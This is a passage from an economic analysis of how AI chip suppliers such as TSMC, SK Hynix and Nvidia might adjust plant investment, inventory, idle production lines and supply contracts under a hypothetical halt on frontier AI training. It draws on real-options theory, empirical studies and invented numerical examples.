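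In Bernanke's model, delay costs a fixed amount, so the decision to wait depends only on the possible bad outcomes, not on how good the good outcome is. The good outcome has a small effect in the factory example, because postponing a larger gain costs more interest. Even so, the factory's value after a prompt lifting would have to rise from 150 to about 613 before the supplier built at once. Raising its value in a continuing halt from 30 to about 93 would have the same effect. *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"* makes the related point that the profit level at which companies invest can stay the same when only the highest possible profits change.

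Optimistic forecasts of demand after a halt would therefore do little to keep suppliers building. Suppliers would be more willing to build a plant if it had other uses during a long halt. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports that TSMC is already converting machines from one generation of manufacturing process to a newer one and moving production among three generations. It does this to relieve shortages, but the same flexibility would limit its losses if orders for the newest AI chips fell. A line that can make only one kind of AI memory would offer less protection.

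### What a supplier expects to learn

Waiting is useful only if the supplier learns something in the meantime. Bernanke noted that uncertainty which nobody expects to resolve soon does not affect the investment decision. If the supplier in the example would know no more about the halt in a year than it does today, waiting would only postpone an expected gain of 2, reducing it to 1.8, so the supplier would build now. If the factory were worth less than 100 on average, the supplier would cancel.

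If a ban lasted until scientists reached consensus, suppliers might see no prospect of learning when it would end. They would then decide on their best guess of the average outcome, and some would cancel immediately. An official review in three months would give them a strong reason to wait. In the factory example, learning the answer after three months instead of a year raises the value of waiting from 27.3 to 29.3. Frequent reviews could therefore lead to more postponements but less lost time.

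Bernanke also worked out an example that resembles an open-ended halt. A country that imports energy faces an exporters' cartel, which may collapse at any time but looks more permanent the longer it survives. Investors can buy energy-intensive machines, which pay best if the cartel collapses and worst if it survives. They can also buy energy-saving machines, which pay a middling return either way, or hold their money and earn nothing.

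At first, investors expect the cartel to fail and keep buying the energy-hungry machines. As it survives, they become unsure and stop investing, although both kinds of machine would earn more than idle money. Once the cartel looks permanent, they spend all their savings on energy-saving machines. The returns don't need to differ much to cause this pause. If investors value next period's income at 90 per cent of today's and give the cartel an even chance of surviving that long, they stop investing when each of the three returns is less than about 82 per cent of the next one up.

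Chip suppliers could behave similarly in an open-ended halt. They might keep building for frontier training for some months, then stop, and later commit to plants for products that would sell without it, such as ordinary memory or chips designed to run existing models. Their spending could recover during the halt. But the new plants might not suit frontier training, so even a supplier that had adapted well to the halt could be short of the right capacity if training resumed.

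### Construction time and the cost of being late

The basic theory assumes that a plant is ready soon after a company decides to build it. Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange (1996), in *Investment Lags*, showed that a long gap between decision and completion weakens the case for waiting and can even reverse it. A company that waits for good news then has nothing to sell until construction ends. The more the market can improve, the more the company may miss. A company that starts early can abandon the project if the market worsens, which limits its loss.

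In the factory example, a supplier that waits could miss the rush of orders when training resumes. If the late factory is worth V after the halt is lifted, instead of 150, waiting is worth 0.6 × (V − 100) / 1.1. Building now gains 2, so waiting is better only if V is above about 103.7.

Opening late would have to reduce the factory's value by about 31 per cent to have this effect. A factory with steady profits over ten years would lose much less than that by opening a year late. The loss could be larger for a supplier of AI chips, because new generations of chips earn the most in their first years and a customer that switches to a rival's product may not come back. But a one-year delay probably wouldn't cost most suppliers nearly a third of a factory's value.

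Later theoretical work also suggests that construction time reduces the value of waiting but doesn't always eliminate it. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-build and the inverse U-shape investment-uncertainty relationship*, modified the Bar-Ilan and Strange model and found that uncertainty still discourages investment when construction is quick enough. When construction takes long enough, some uncertainty encourages investment, but a great deal discourages it. Longer construction times widen the range over which uncertainty encourages investment.

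*Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* finds that a company should choose the same plant size and timing as it would if it knew the future, provided that construction takes longer than a certain threshold and the company does not discount future money. Chip suppliers do discount future money, especially when interest rates are as high as they were in 2026, so the result is useful only as a limiting case.

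A supplier can also build in stages. Majd and Pindyck (1987), in *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*, modelled a company that spends over a long construction period, can adjust its spending as news arrives, and earns nothing until the project is complete. They warned that even moderate uncertainty can make it misleading to judge such projects by the usual method of comparing cost with expected value.

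Chip plants suit this approach because the machines cost much more than the building but go in later. Suppose a factory costs 100, with 25 for the shell and 75 for the machines. The supplier builds the shell now, then pays for the machines in a year only if the halt has lifted. In that case, the factory opens as early as if the supplier had committed to everything at the start. If the halt continues, the supplier loses the 25 it spent on the shell.

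| Decision | Gain if the halt lifts | Gain if it continues | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the whole factory now | 50 | −70 | 2 |
| Wait a year, then build if the halt has lifted | 45.5 | 0 | 27.3 |
| Build the shell now, then add machines if the halt has lifted | 56.8 | −25 | 24.1 |

All amounts are invented and in today's values. If the halt is lifted, the gain from building the shell first exceeds 50 because the supplier pays for the machines a year later. Waiting is still slightly better than building the shell if a late factory loses no value. But building the shell first becomes the best choice if a one-year delay cuts the factory's value by more than about 4 per cent, from 150 to below about 144. A loss of that size is much more plausible than one of 31 per cent. Long construction times are therefore a better reason to start shells than to order everything that goes in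 them.

### Evidence from drilling, corporate investment and trade

*The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* (Kellogg 2014) tested the theory on oil drilling in Texas from 1993 to 2003. A company cannot recover the cost of a well once it has drilled it, but it can usually wait to drill. Kellogg used options on oil futures to measure how volatile the market expected oil prices to be. When expected volatility rose, companies drilled less, and the drop was about as large as would be optimal in a model of the option to wait.

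This is unusually direct evidence that companies act on the option to wait, even without being given the formula. But drilling a well takes far less time than building a chip plant, so the study tests the theory where the objection about construction time is weakest. Oil companies could also use a market price to gauge the uncertainty they faced, while chip suppliers have no comparable market for how long a training halt might last.

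In *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment* (2016), Huseyin Gulen and Mihai Ion compared investment by listed American companies with an index of uncertainty about government policy, based largely on newspaper coverage. When the index doubled, quarterly investment rates fell by about 8.7 per cent relative to their average. As the theory predicts, the effect was stronger for companies whose investments were harder to reverse, a group that would include chip makers.

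Policy uncertainty usually rises in bad economic times, when companies would invest less anyway. Gulen and Ion tried to separate the two effects, partly by removing movements that the American policy uncertainty index shared with Canada's. They still attributed about two-thirds of the 32 per cent fall in corporate investment during the 2007–2009 financial crisis to policy uncertainty, which seems a lot for a period when credit and sales were collapsing. Their comparison between more and less reversible investments is more convincing than that estimate.

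Before China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, the US Congress could withdraw its ordinary tariff rates from Chinese goods in an annual vote. It never did, but withdrawal would have raised the average tariff from about 4 per cent to about 31 per cent. In *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare* (2017), Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão compared products that faced larger and smaller potential increases. They concluded that reducing the threat accounted for more than a third of the growth in China's exports to the United States from 2000 to 2005.

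The study is relevant to chip suppliers even after a halt ends, because Chinese exporters had been able to sell at the low tariff throughout. A supplier might hesitate to build if regulators could easily reimpose the ban, even when training was legal and customers were ordering. Pindyck argued on similar grounds that stable and credible policy may encourage investment more than tax incentives do.

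Unpredictable policy can also speed up investment. Kevin Hassett and Gilbert Metcalf (1999), in *Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy*, modelled companies that receive a tax credit for investing. When the after-tax cost of investment drifted continuously and unpredictably, more uncertainty delayed investment. When the credit jumped between a high and a low rate, more uncertainty could make companies invest sooner, because they knew the high rate might not last. These results come from a theoretical model and simulations, unlike those of the three empirical studies.

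A halt would resemble the jumping credit if it gave companies a temporary chance to secure a permanent benefit. For example, a law that exempted factories already under construction would encourage suppliers to break ground before it took effect. But a plant that takes three years to build would open too late to serve a brief period of permitted training. During such a period, a supplier could sell existing stock or raise output from existing lines without changing its expansion plans.

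### Suppliers' spending plans in late 2026

In July, TSMC raised its 2026 capex budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, and its shares fell 4 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *TSMC posted record $40 billion revenue. Its stock fell 4%*). *What to know about the AI chip stock selloff* (ABC News, 2026) linked the wider slump in chip shares to profit-taking and to worries about interest rates and the scale of AI investment. Shareholders were therefore already uneasy about expansion before AI companies called for slower development.

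Despite those calls in September, TSMC left its capex budget unchanged in October and raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44 per cent (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). It repeated that total spending in 2026–2028 would be significantly higher than in the previous three years, but said it was too early to give a figure beyond 2026. Analysts' forecasts for 2027 spending averaged $75 billion, and 张 reported that Goldman Sachs expected $85 billion and UBS $90 billion.

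Gulen and Ion's average gives a very rough idea of scale. If TSMC had reacted to a doubling of general policy uncertainty like the average company in their sample, its capex would have fallen by about $5.4 billion from the middle of its 2026 range. A halt aimed at a major part of TSMC's market could cause a larger cut, although other customers are waiting for its capacity.

In October, TSMC said it had seen no sign of slowing demand. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*, presented this as a rebuttal after calls to slow AI development and doubts about funding had pushed down Asian chip shares. TSMC expected supply to be even tighter in 2027. It said it had checked cloud companies' finances, construction and power supply, and had sent teams to inspect conditions in the United States.

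These checks could catch a data centre that will open late or a customer that can't pay, but they would not show whether a legislature was about to ban frontier training, because a data centre with money and electricity can still lose permission to train. TSMC's answer is good evidence about demand in October 2026 but weak evidence about its plans for a halt.

SK Hynix was at least as confident. It expected the global memory shortage to last through 2030, and long-term agreements covered more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028 (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). Managers told analysts that its DRAM (the main type of working memory) and high-bandwidth memory were effectively sold out through 2029, although that included quantities still under negotiation (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*).

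SK Hynix also said customers wanted more than twice what it could supply. If all the demand were real, a halt could remove half of it before the company had capacity to spare. But the bullwhip effect has probably inflated the figure, and buyers would reduce their requests once they expected the shortage to ease. The agreements include customer deposits, which protect some of the investment, but the company would still have to decide what to do about plants due to open after the current contracts expire.

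SK Hynix said its capital spending would rise considerably in 2027 to pay for advanced machines, its first factory in the South Korean city of Yongin and other infrastructure. Its chief financial officer, Kim Woo-hyun, expected strong growth in AI infrastructure even after allowing for some possible adjustments to customers' investment, but he was not discussing a legal halt. When an analyst raised the risk of oversupply, managers replied that more investment and factories would not necessarily mean more supply, because advanced memory takes more resources to produce.

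SK Hynix said it would base its 2027 investment on visible medium- and long-term demand, profitability and efficiency, and would spend it in stages, according to 이데일리's *내년 투자 규모 확대…투자 단계적 집행* (2026). It treated basic infrastructure separately, as preparation for longer-term demand. This is already close to the shell-first approach, although the company adopted it for ordinary business reasons.

Samsung and SK Hynix together plan to spend more than $500 billion on new chip clusters in South Korea, according to Fan. That spending involves many separate decisions, and a supplier can stop after one phase without abandoning the phases it has finished. Each company has therefore committed to less than its full planned spending.

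By November, outsiders doubted the later phases more, even without a halt. 阿尔法工场's *卖出AI硬件，已成为全球投资者共识* (2026) reported that the research firm SemiAnalysis had cut its forecast of worldwide spending on AI accelerators, the main processors in AI data centres. The firm lowered its 2027 forecast by 19 per cent, to $627 billion, and its 2030 forecast by 40 per cent, to $923 billion. Spending would still grow, but the cuts were largest for the years when plants planned now would open. If a halt came on top of weaker demand, suppliers would have fewer other buyers and more reason to wait.

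### Shells, machines and later phases under each regime

Suppliers would probably finish nearly complete plants under any of the three regimes. Cancelling can't recover money already spent, so that money doesn't affect the decision. In the factory example, finishing immediately beats waiting once the remaining cost falls below about 44, even if lateness costs nothing. TSMC has completed the building for its second Arizona plant and is installing machines, with production expected to begin in the third quarter of 2027. If a halt reduced orders, TSMC could finish the plant and then mothball it or leave part of it idle, but it would have little reason to abandon it now.

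A fixed-term halt would give suppliers little reason to stop building plant shells, because the halt would probably end long before a new plant opened. Suppliers could delay some payments by a few months, but this would save little and could put the opening at risk. In an open-ended conditional halt, they would have reason to finish the shells already under construction but start new ones only where a delay would be expensive. Under run-by-run approval, a supplier could build enough shells for a high rate of approvals and equip them gradually as it learned how strict regulators were.

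The decision is harder for machines on order, because a supplier that cancels may lose both its deposit and its place in the queue. Suppose it has paid 25 for the shell and 20 in non-refundable deposits. It still has 55 to pay, which is above the threshold of 44, so it would rather postpone the machines than take them now. Once it has paid about 11 more, it would do better to take them and finish the plant, even during the halt.

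A machine maker would agree to postpone an order more easily if other chip makers wanted the delivery slot. TSMC says equipment is in short supply, so a supplier that postponed alone could probably find another to take its slot. During a global halt, many suppliers would ask to postpone at once, and machine makers would have more reason to enforce their contracts. If the halt had a fixed term, the two sides could agree on a new delivery date. If it were open-ended, they would have to agree on who bears the cost of having no delivery date.

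Later expansion phases are the easiest to postpone and would probably account for most of the fall in capex. In July, TSMC said it would invest another $100 billion in Arizona and build four more plants there, but gave no definite timetable, according to 金融界's *台积电：人工智能相关需求极其强劲* (2026). TSMC could delay those plants without leaving a building half finished, and the public might not learn of the delay because it would miss no announced date.

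Even a fixed-term halt could delay later phases if suppliers did not trust the end date. Suppose they see a 10 per cent chance the government will extend the halt, and the payoffs are otherwise as before. Building now gains 38 on average and waiting gains 40.9, so waiting is slightly better. A supplier would still build now if being late reduced the factory's value by more than about 4. A small doubt about the date would therefore delay the plants for which timing mattered least.

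Under an open-ended conditional halt, suppliers would have a much stronger reason to postpone later phases, at least while they expected news about the lifting condition. Suppliers that could follow an agency's hiring and draft rules might approve one phase at a time. If they had no useful signals about the condition, they would be more likely to cancel some sites, or to redesign them for other products as the investors in Bernanke's example did.

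Under run-by-run approval, suppliers would have to decide how many factories to build before knowing how many runs would be approved. In the earlier example, ten runs each have a 70 per cent chance of approval. Suppose that each approved run needs one factory, each factory has the payoffs used above, and one year of decisions reveals lasting demand. A supplier should then build a factory now only if the chance that it will be needed is at least 94 per cent. If decisions are independent, the chance of five or more approvals is 95 per cent, so the supplier should build five factories and wait before adding more.

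If one policy governs all the permits, as in the earlier example of lenient and strict years, the supplier should build one factory now instead of five. It still expects seven approvals on average, but the chance of at least two is only 90 per cent, compared with 97 per cent for at least one. Case-by-case permits would support capacity investment only if suppliers believed that regulators were deciding each permit separately.

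Suppliers might still build the plants they had postponed. Stokey (2016), in *Wait-and-see*, modelled companies that stop investing while they await a one-time change in tax policy. Once they know the outcome, they carry out the postponed projects, producing a temporary burst of investment. If a halt ended for everyone on the same day, chip suppliers would all want machines and construction workers at about the same time. Equipment makers that had reduced capacity could not serve them all at once, so some plants would be delayed further.

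## Inventory and idle production lines

When a halt began, suppliers would have thousands of chips part-way through production, a more urgent problem than the factories due to open in 2029. A supplier could finish the chips and store them, sell them for uses other than AI training, or stop the line. Its best choice would depend on when it expected training to resume and how soon a newer chip would replace the stored ones.

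### From wafer to server

Production begins when the foundry feeds a blank silicon disc, called a wafer, into its line. Over the next three months or more, machines build circuits on the wafer in hundreds of steps, using stencils that fit only one chip design. The foundry then tests the wafer and cuts it into processors, called dies. A packaging company mounts each die beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Assembly firms fit the packaged chips to circuit boards and build the boards into server racks with networking, power and cooling.

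| Stage | Can production stop here? | Other uses | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wafers | Yes | Any chip the line can make | Easy |
| Wafers in process | Only at certain safe points | Almost none after the first layers | Limited |
| Processor dies | Yes | The same processor, or a cheaper version of it | Easy in dry, sealed conditions |
| Memory stacks | Yes | Other processors with matching connections | Easy in dry, sealed conditions |
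| Packaged chips | Yes | Any data centre that uses that model | Easy, but the chips lose value |
| Server racks | Yes | Inference, if the power and cooling suit | Bulky, with the most money tied up |

A foundry can't switch off a line while wafers are partway through it. Some steps have to follow each other within hours, before the wafer's exposed surface deteriorates, so the foundry first has to run the wafers to a point where they can safely be left.

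Suppliers often do best to pause production just before packaging, while the memory can still go to another processor, but packaging, testing and assembly then add weeks to delivery once training resumes. Pausing there also moves the idle time from the foundry to the packaging companies, which are expanding. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026) lists Amkor, Siliconware and several makers of package parts among the partners Nvidia plans to increase capacity with.

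Finished AI chips have few buyers other than data centres. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) calculates that data centres accounted for about 93 per cent of Nvidia's sales in the quarter to 25 October, with all other customers accounting for about $8.2 billion. Gamers and designers could not absorb much of the surplus, so most of it would have to go to inference. Nvidia does not report training and inference sales separately, so it is hard to judge how much inference customers would take.

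Early in a halt, customers would probably still buy many of the chips. Martin (2026) reports in *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* that Nvidia has indicated production could fall roughly $100 billion short of demand next year. But some of that unmet demand is for training, and a halt would also free chips that customers already own.

### Why stored chips lose value

A chip stored for a year works as well as it did when it was made. It loses value because buyers can get a better one and data centres have limited space and electricity.

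Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chip costs 100 and that housing and powering it costs another 50 over its life. A new chip then comes out that does twice the work for the same price and running cost. A buyer can get two units of work for 150, or 75 each. The old chip does one unit and still costs 50 to run, so the buyer will pay no more than 25 for it.

Nvidia plans to keep to its yearly release cycle. Its Vera Rubin systems began shipping in the quarter ending 25 October 2026. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that Vera Rubin Ultra will follow in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. At that pace, a 12-month halt would include a new release whenever it started, while a six-month halt would have about an even chance of including one.

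Large customers also switch to new chips quickly. Kerravala reports that the biggest cloud companies put Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time they needed for its predecessor, Grace Blackwell. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026).

Sales of older chip generations can shrink to very little. According to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call, Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, brought in about $2 billion in its 13th quarter on sale. Nvidia's total revenue that quarter was $57 billion. Yet VectorShift also reports that the Hopper chips customers already had were fully used. Hopper sales probably fell partly because Nvidia had moved its production to newer chips, so the figure is poor evidence of what a large unsold stock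 of Hoppers would have fetched. In a shortage, old stock could sell for much more than 25.

A supplier could also protect the value of its unsold chips by delaying its next chip until the halt ended, but it would risk losing inference customers to any rival that did not wait. Chip makers are worse placed here than Boeing, which stored undelivered 737 MAX aircraft for many months and could still sell them as current models.

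### Stock with an unknown sale date

In a hypothetical example, a chip costs 40 to make and sells for 100 if the halt lifts within 12 months. After that it sells for 20, because a new generation has arrived. The example ignores storage costs and interest.

If the halt is certain to last 12 months, the chip is worth 100. Now suppose that the halt has no end date and is equally likely to lift in any month, however long it has already lasted. If its average length is m months, the chance that it lifts within 12 months is 1 − e^(−12/m), treating time as continuous. The chip's expected value is therefore

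20 + 80 × (1 − e^(−12/m)).

| Average length of halt | Value if the length is certain | Expected value if the end date is random |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 100 | 70.6 |
| 18 months | 20 | 58.9 |
| 36 months | 20 | 42.7 |

Not knowing the end date costs the supplier 29.4 per chip when the expected halt is 12 months. When the expected halt is 18 months, the supplier gains 38.9 from the uncertainty, because the halt may lift before the new generation arrives, whereas a halt known to last 18 months would not.

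The gain is smaller than it looks because the table covers only old chips. A supplier that knew the halt would last 18 months would stop making old chips, sell its existing stock for inference, and start making the new generation in time for month 18. If the end date were random, it might have the wrong generation in stock when training resumed.

The 12-month case also depends on the halt ending just before the price drops. If the price instead fell steadily from 100 to 20 over 24 months, the chip would be worth 60 after a halt fixed at 12 months and about 65 on average after a halt of random length. A supplier would then have no reason to prefer the fixed date, at least for its inventory.

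A chip stored during an open-ended halt loses expected value even if the monthly chance of the halt lifting stays the same. If such halts last 12 months on average, the chip's expected value falls from 70.6 at the start to 51.5 after six months, because the halt then has only six months left to lift before the new release. After about eight and a half months, the chip is worth less than the 40 it cost, and the supplier may have to take a write-down, an accounting loss that lowers the stock's recorded value. There would still be a one-in-four chance that the halt lifts before the new release and the supplier sells the chips for 100.

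Companies with high profit margins can take this risk more easily. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8 per cent in the October quarter, so goods it sold for 100 cost it about 25. At that cost, the chip in the example would be worth making for stock even if the halt were expected to last 36 months. The weakest assumption is the resale price of 20, which could fall further if every supplier sold off old chips at once.

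### Purchase commitments and write-downs

A chip designer such as Nvidia promises to buy memory, wafers and manufacturing capacity long before it sells the finished product. Its suppliers want these commitments because they have to pay for factories. If customers then postpone their orders, the designer still receives the parts it committed to buy.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a designer has committed to buying parts for 120 chips at 40 per chip. Its customers postpone their orders for a year but don't cancel any. The designer makes the chips, but by the time the customers return they want the new generation, so the old chips sell for 20 each. The designer loses 2,400, even though every customer came back. If it could have cancelled half of the parts without charge, it would have lost 1,200.

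A company can record a loss on parts long before it sells them. If it expects to have more parts than it can use, it records a charge for the excess, including parts it has promised to buy but not yet received. In its filing for the quarter to 26 July, Nvidia (2026) listed a $2.1 billion liability for excess purchase obligations. During the quarter, it also charged $784 million for inventory that had lost value and $201 million for surplus purchase commitments. In the first half of the previous year, the two charges came to about $6.3 billion, largely because of a write-down on chips for China.

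The filing put Nvidia's inventory at $31.6 billion, equal to about four months of its cost of sales. Finished goods were only $6.9 billion of that. Hsiao (2026), in *Nvidia's inventory build shifts upstream as memory costs bite*, found that raw materials and partly finished products had risen from 42 to 78 per cent of the total in a year, as Nvidia bought scarce memory ahead of Vera Rubin. Unfinished stock would give Nvidia more choices in a halt than finished servers would, but memory bought for one generation of processor may not fit the next.

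Nvidia's supply commitments are far larger than its inventory. They rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter, mainly for memory, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*. Schilling reported in *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* that they had reached $390 billion by November. A year earlier they were $50.3 billion, according to a copy of Nvidia's accounts published by Boardroom Alpha, so they grew almost eightfold while quarterly revenue doubled.

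Of the $279 billion in purchase commitments in July, $92 billion was due by the end of January 2027, $87 billion in the following financial year and $88 billion in the year after that. Assuming even spending within each year, roughly $136 billion would have fallen due during a 12-month halt that began on 26 July. A halt of two and a half years would have covered $267 billion, or nearly all of the commitments. Much of this purchasing is for inference, so only part of it would have become surplus.

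According to the July filing, Nvidia can cancel, reschedule or adjust some of the agreements before it places firm orders, possibly at extra cost. The agreements also cover several generations of product. With a fixed-term halt, Nvidia might be able to delay many deliveries by a year and use the parts in later chips. With an open-ended halt, it could not give its suppliers new delivery dates, and they would have more reason to insist on the original ones.

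According to *Nvidias dolda miljardrisk* (Colliander, 2026), Nvidia's auditor has singled out the company's commitments to buy parts as the most difficult judgement in the audit. Nvidia has to estimate whether it will sell enough to use the parts, and under an open-ended halt that estimate would depend on predicting political decisions.

As a very rough illustration, suppose a halt left Nvidia with a surplus equal to a tenth of its $390 billion in commitments, and it could recover half the cost of that surplus. The charge would be $19.5 billion, about a quarter of its operating income in the October quarter. Nvidia could absorb that, at least while inference sales held up. A smaller designer with thinner margins and similar commitments relative to its size might not.

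These commitments protect Nvidia's suppliers. A South Korean memory maker with a binding agreement gets paid even for parts that nobody needs, so the loss falls on Nvidia in California instead. The protection ends with the contract, though, and Nvidia might later buy less from a memory maker that made it take every delivery.

### Keeping lines ready or mothballing them

When stock is no longer worth building, the supplier can pay each month to keep the production line and its staff ready to restart at once. Alternatively, it can mothball the line, which saves most of that money but makes the restart slow.

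An idle chip line is expensive because much of the plant has to keep running. The clean room needs a constant flow of filtered air at a steady temperature, pumps must maintain the vacuum inside many machines, and service engineers have to look after all of this equipment. Technicians also run occasional test wafers to check that the machines are still properly adjusted. The company has to keep paying workers who have little to do, because replacements would take months to train.

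To mothball the line, the company shuts down and seals the machines and lets staff go or moves them elsewhere. Before it can make chips to sell again, it has to rehire, restart the machines and requalify the process, which involves making test wafers until the line reliably produces working chips. Customers may also want to test samples first.

Accidents at chip plants give some idea of how long a restart takes. After a fire in March 2021 at its plant in Naka, Japan, the chip maker Renesas needed about four weeks to resume production and about three months to return to its earlier output. Renesas had to replace burnt machines, which a company reopening a mothballed line would not have to do. But it still had its workforce, and carmakers that needed its chips sent people to help. Advanced AI chips also take more manufacturing steps than the car chips made at Naka, so restarting a mothballed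 AI line could well take longer.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that keeping a production line ready costs 5 a month, keeping it mothballed costs 1 a month, and closing and reopening it costs 40 in total. Reopening takes four months, so a supplier that knows when the halt will end can start four months early and miss no sales. Mothballing saves 4 a month, so it is worth the expense if the halt will last more than 10 months.

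If the halt lifts without warning, the supplier also misses four months of sales. Assuming those sales would have earned a profit of 10 a month, mothballing costs 80 before savings, so it is worthwhile only if the supplier expects the halt to last more than 20 months.

| Average length of halt | Cheapest choice with a known date | Cost | Cheapest choice without warning | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
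| 8 months | Keep ready | 40 | Keep ready | 40 |
| 15 months | Mothball | 55 | Keep ready | 75 |
| 36 months | Mothball | 76 | Mothball | 116 |

The costs without warning assume the same constant chance of lifting as in the stock example. Uncertainty adds nothing to the cost of the 8-month halt, because the supplier keeps the line ready either way. It raises the cost of the 15-month halt because the supplier keeps open a line that it would otherwise close. It adds 40 to the cost of the 36-month halt, which is the profit on sales missed during the restart. Four months' notice of lifting would remove the extra cost for the two longer halts.

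A supplier might also keep its lines ready at first and mothball them later, once a missed deadline or a failed vote led it to expect a long halt. Dixit and Pindyck analyse the same choice for oil tankers in their book on investment. Laying up a ship and bringing it back both cost money, so owners have reason to keep sailing at a modest loss, and to leave a laid-up ship idle until freight rates have clearly recovered. Chip suppliers that feared a second ban could likewise leave some lines closed after training resumed.

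Memory makers and TSMC could switch part of their capacity to other products instead of building up inventory or leaving lines idle. Packaging lines built for one type of AI chip would have fewer other uses.

### Stock and production under each regime

Under a fixed-term halt, a supplier should usually build stock ahead of the known end date. The supplier in the earlier example sold 10 units a month for training, with a six-month lead time, so it would have about 60 units in production when a 12-month halt began. If it finished and stored them all, then restarted its lines in month 6, it could meet 60 of the 84 deferred orders as soon as training resumed. With capacity for 12 units a month and new orders taking 10, it would clear the other 24 in a year. Without the stock, clearing the backlog would take 42 months.

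Storing chips works only if buyers still want them later. If a new generation were due in month 4, the supplier would do better to sell the 60 units for inference and use the restart in month 6 to make the new chips. Any plan for a fixed-term halt therefore has to account for both the end of the halt and the next chip release.

Under an open-ended conditional halt, the supplier should generally run its stock down. In the stock example, it should accept any price above 70.6 per chip if the halt lasts 12 months on average, and any price above 42.7 if it lasts 36 months on average. The lowest acceptable price falls every month as the next release approaches. The supplier could still store some dies and memory, and package them when it saw progress towards the lifting condition.

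Under run-by-run approval, the supplier has a reason to keep spare chips for labs that receive permits and want to start quickly. Suppose ten planned runs each have a 70 per cent chance of approval and each needs one batch of chips, which costs 40 and sells for 100. A lab that has to wait buys from a rival, and leftover batches sell for 20. The supplier loses 60 in profit for each batch it is short and 20 for each batch left over. It should therefore stock another batch whenever the chance of needing it is above 20 / (20 + 60), or 25 per cent.

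The supplier loses a third as much on a leftover batch as it earns on a sold one, so it should stock another batch if the chance of selling it is above 25 per cent. If regulators decide each run independently, the chance of at least eight approvals is 38 per cent and the chance of at least nine is 15 per cent, so the supplier should stock eight batches. If one policy governs all ten runs, as in the earlier example of lenient and strict years, the chance that all ten go ahead is 27 per cent, so it should stock ten. Correlated decisions therefore slightly increase the best stock of chips, although they reduced the number of factories worth building in advance, because an unwanted factory loses more than a useful one gains.

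The larger buffer makes the supplier's results vary much more. Its average profit falls only from about 386 to 360, but in a strict year it sells about two batches, has eight left over and loses about 32. It could limit that loss by building the buffer in stages, since it could tell fairly clearly from the first few decisions whether the year was strict.

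## Prices and contracts: who carries the risk of the lifting date

In the run-by-run example, the supplier lost 20 on every batch of chips left over after regulators refused permits. A contract could have made the lab pay for those batches. Buyers and suppliers already use contracts to split the cost of late data centres and falling prices, and the same terms would determine who pays for chips that a training ban makes surplus.

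### What happens to a signed order

Suppose a lab has ordered a batch of chips for 100 (the numbers here are invented). The supplier has spent 40 making it when the government bans frontier training. The batch is now worth 20, whether the lab uses it to run existing models or the supplier sells it to another buyer for inference.

| Contract term | Buyer pays | Buyer's gain or loss | Supplier's gain or loss |
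|---|---|---|---|
| Free cancellation | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| Deposit of 15, lost on cancellation | 15 | −15 | −5 |
| Take-or-pay on 80 per cent of the order | 80 | −64 | +44 |
| Non-cancellable order | 100 | −80 | +60 |
| Change-in-law clause that releases the buyer | 0 | 0 | −20 |

The two results add up to −20 in every row, because the batch cost 40 and is worth 20 whoever owns it. Once the chips exist, the contract can only shift that loss from one company to the other.

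Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer pays for an agreed quantity even if it does not take delivery. These contracts are common in natural gas, where they often let the buyer collect the undelivered gas later. Unlike gas, chips go out of date, so a chip contract would have to specify whether the buyer could collect a newer generation after the halt. If it could not, the buyer would bear the chips' loss of value while it waited.

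A capacity reservation fee buys a right to future production, not the chips. If a ban arrives, the buyer can let the right lapse and lose only the fee.

Buyers might argue that the ban excuses them from paying. Most supply contracts contain a force majeure clause, which suspends a company's duties when an event outside its control prevents it from carrying them out, and some also have a clause on changes in law. But a training ban would only remove a lab's main reason for wanting chips, which courts seldom accept as an excuse. The lab could still legally accept the chips and pay for them.

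The Michigan Court of Appeals rejected a similar argument in 2015. Kyocera, a Japanese solar panel maker, had signed take-or-pay contracts for silicon with the American supplier Hemlock. When solar prices collapsed, Kyocera blamed Chinese subsidies and relied on a clause covering acts of government. The court held that the clause did not protect Kyocera from a change in market prices.

Two English cases from 1903 suggest that whether a halt would excuse a chip buyer from its contract depends heavily on what else the chips could do. In *Krell v Henry*, a man had rented rooms to watch Edward VII's coronation procession. When the king fell ill and the procession did not take place, the court excused the man from paying the rest of the rent. In *Herne Bay Steam Boat v Hutton*, a man had hired a boat to watch the king review the fleet and to cruise around the ships. The king cancelled the review,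 but the ships were still there to see, so the court held the hirer to the contract. AI chips that can still run existing models are more like the boat, so a halt would be less likely to excuse their buyer.

A clause that clearly covered training bans would give the buyer more protection. Such clauses often allow either side to end the contract if the event lasts longer than a set period, such as 180 days. Under a 180-day limit, a four-month fixed-term halt would only postpone the order. In an open-ended halt, the supplier might not know until day 180 whether the buyer would end the contract.

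### Forward sales, reservation fees and refusal charges

If suppliers know that a halt will end in month 12, they can sell chips forward, which means agreeing now on a price and quantity for delivery in that month. They can then use the signed orders to decide how many wafers to start in month 6. Buyers get guaranteed supply when orders surge at the end of the halt.

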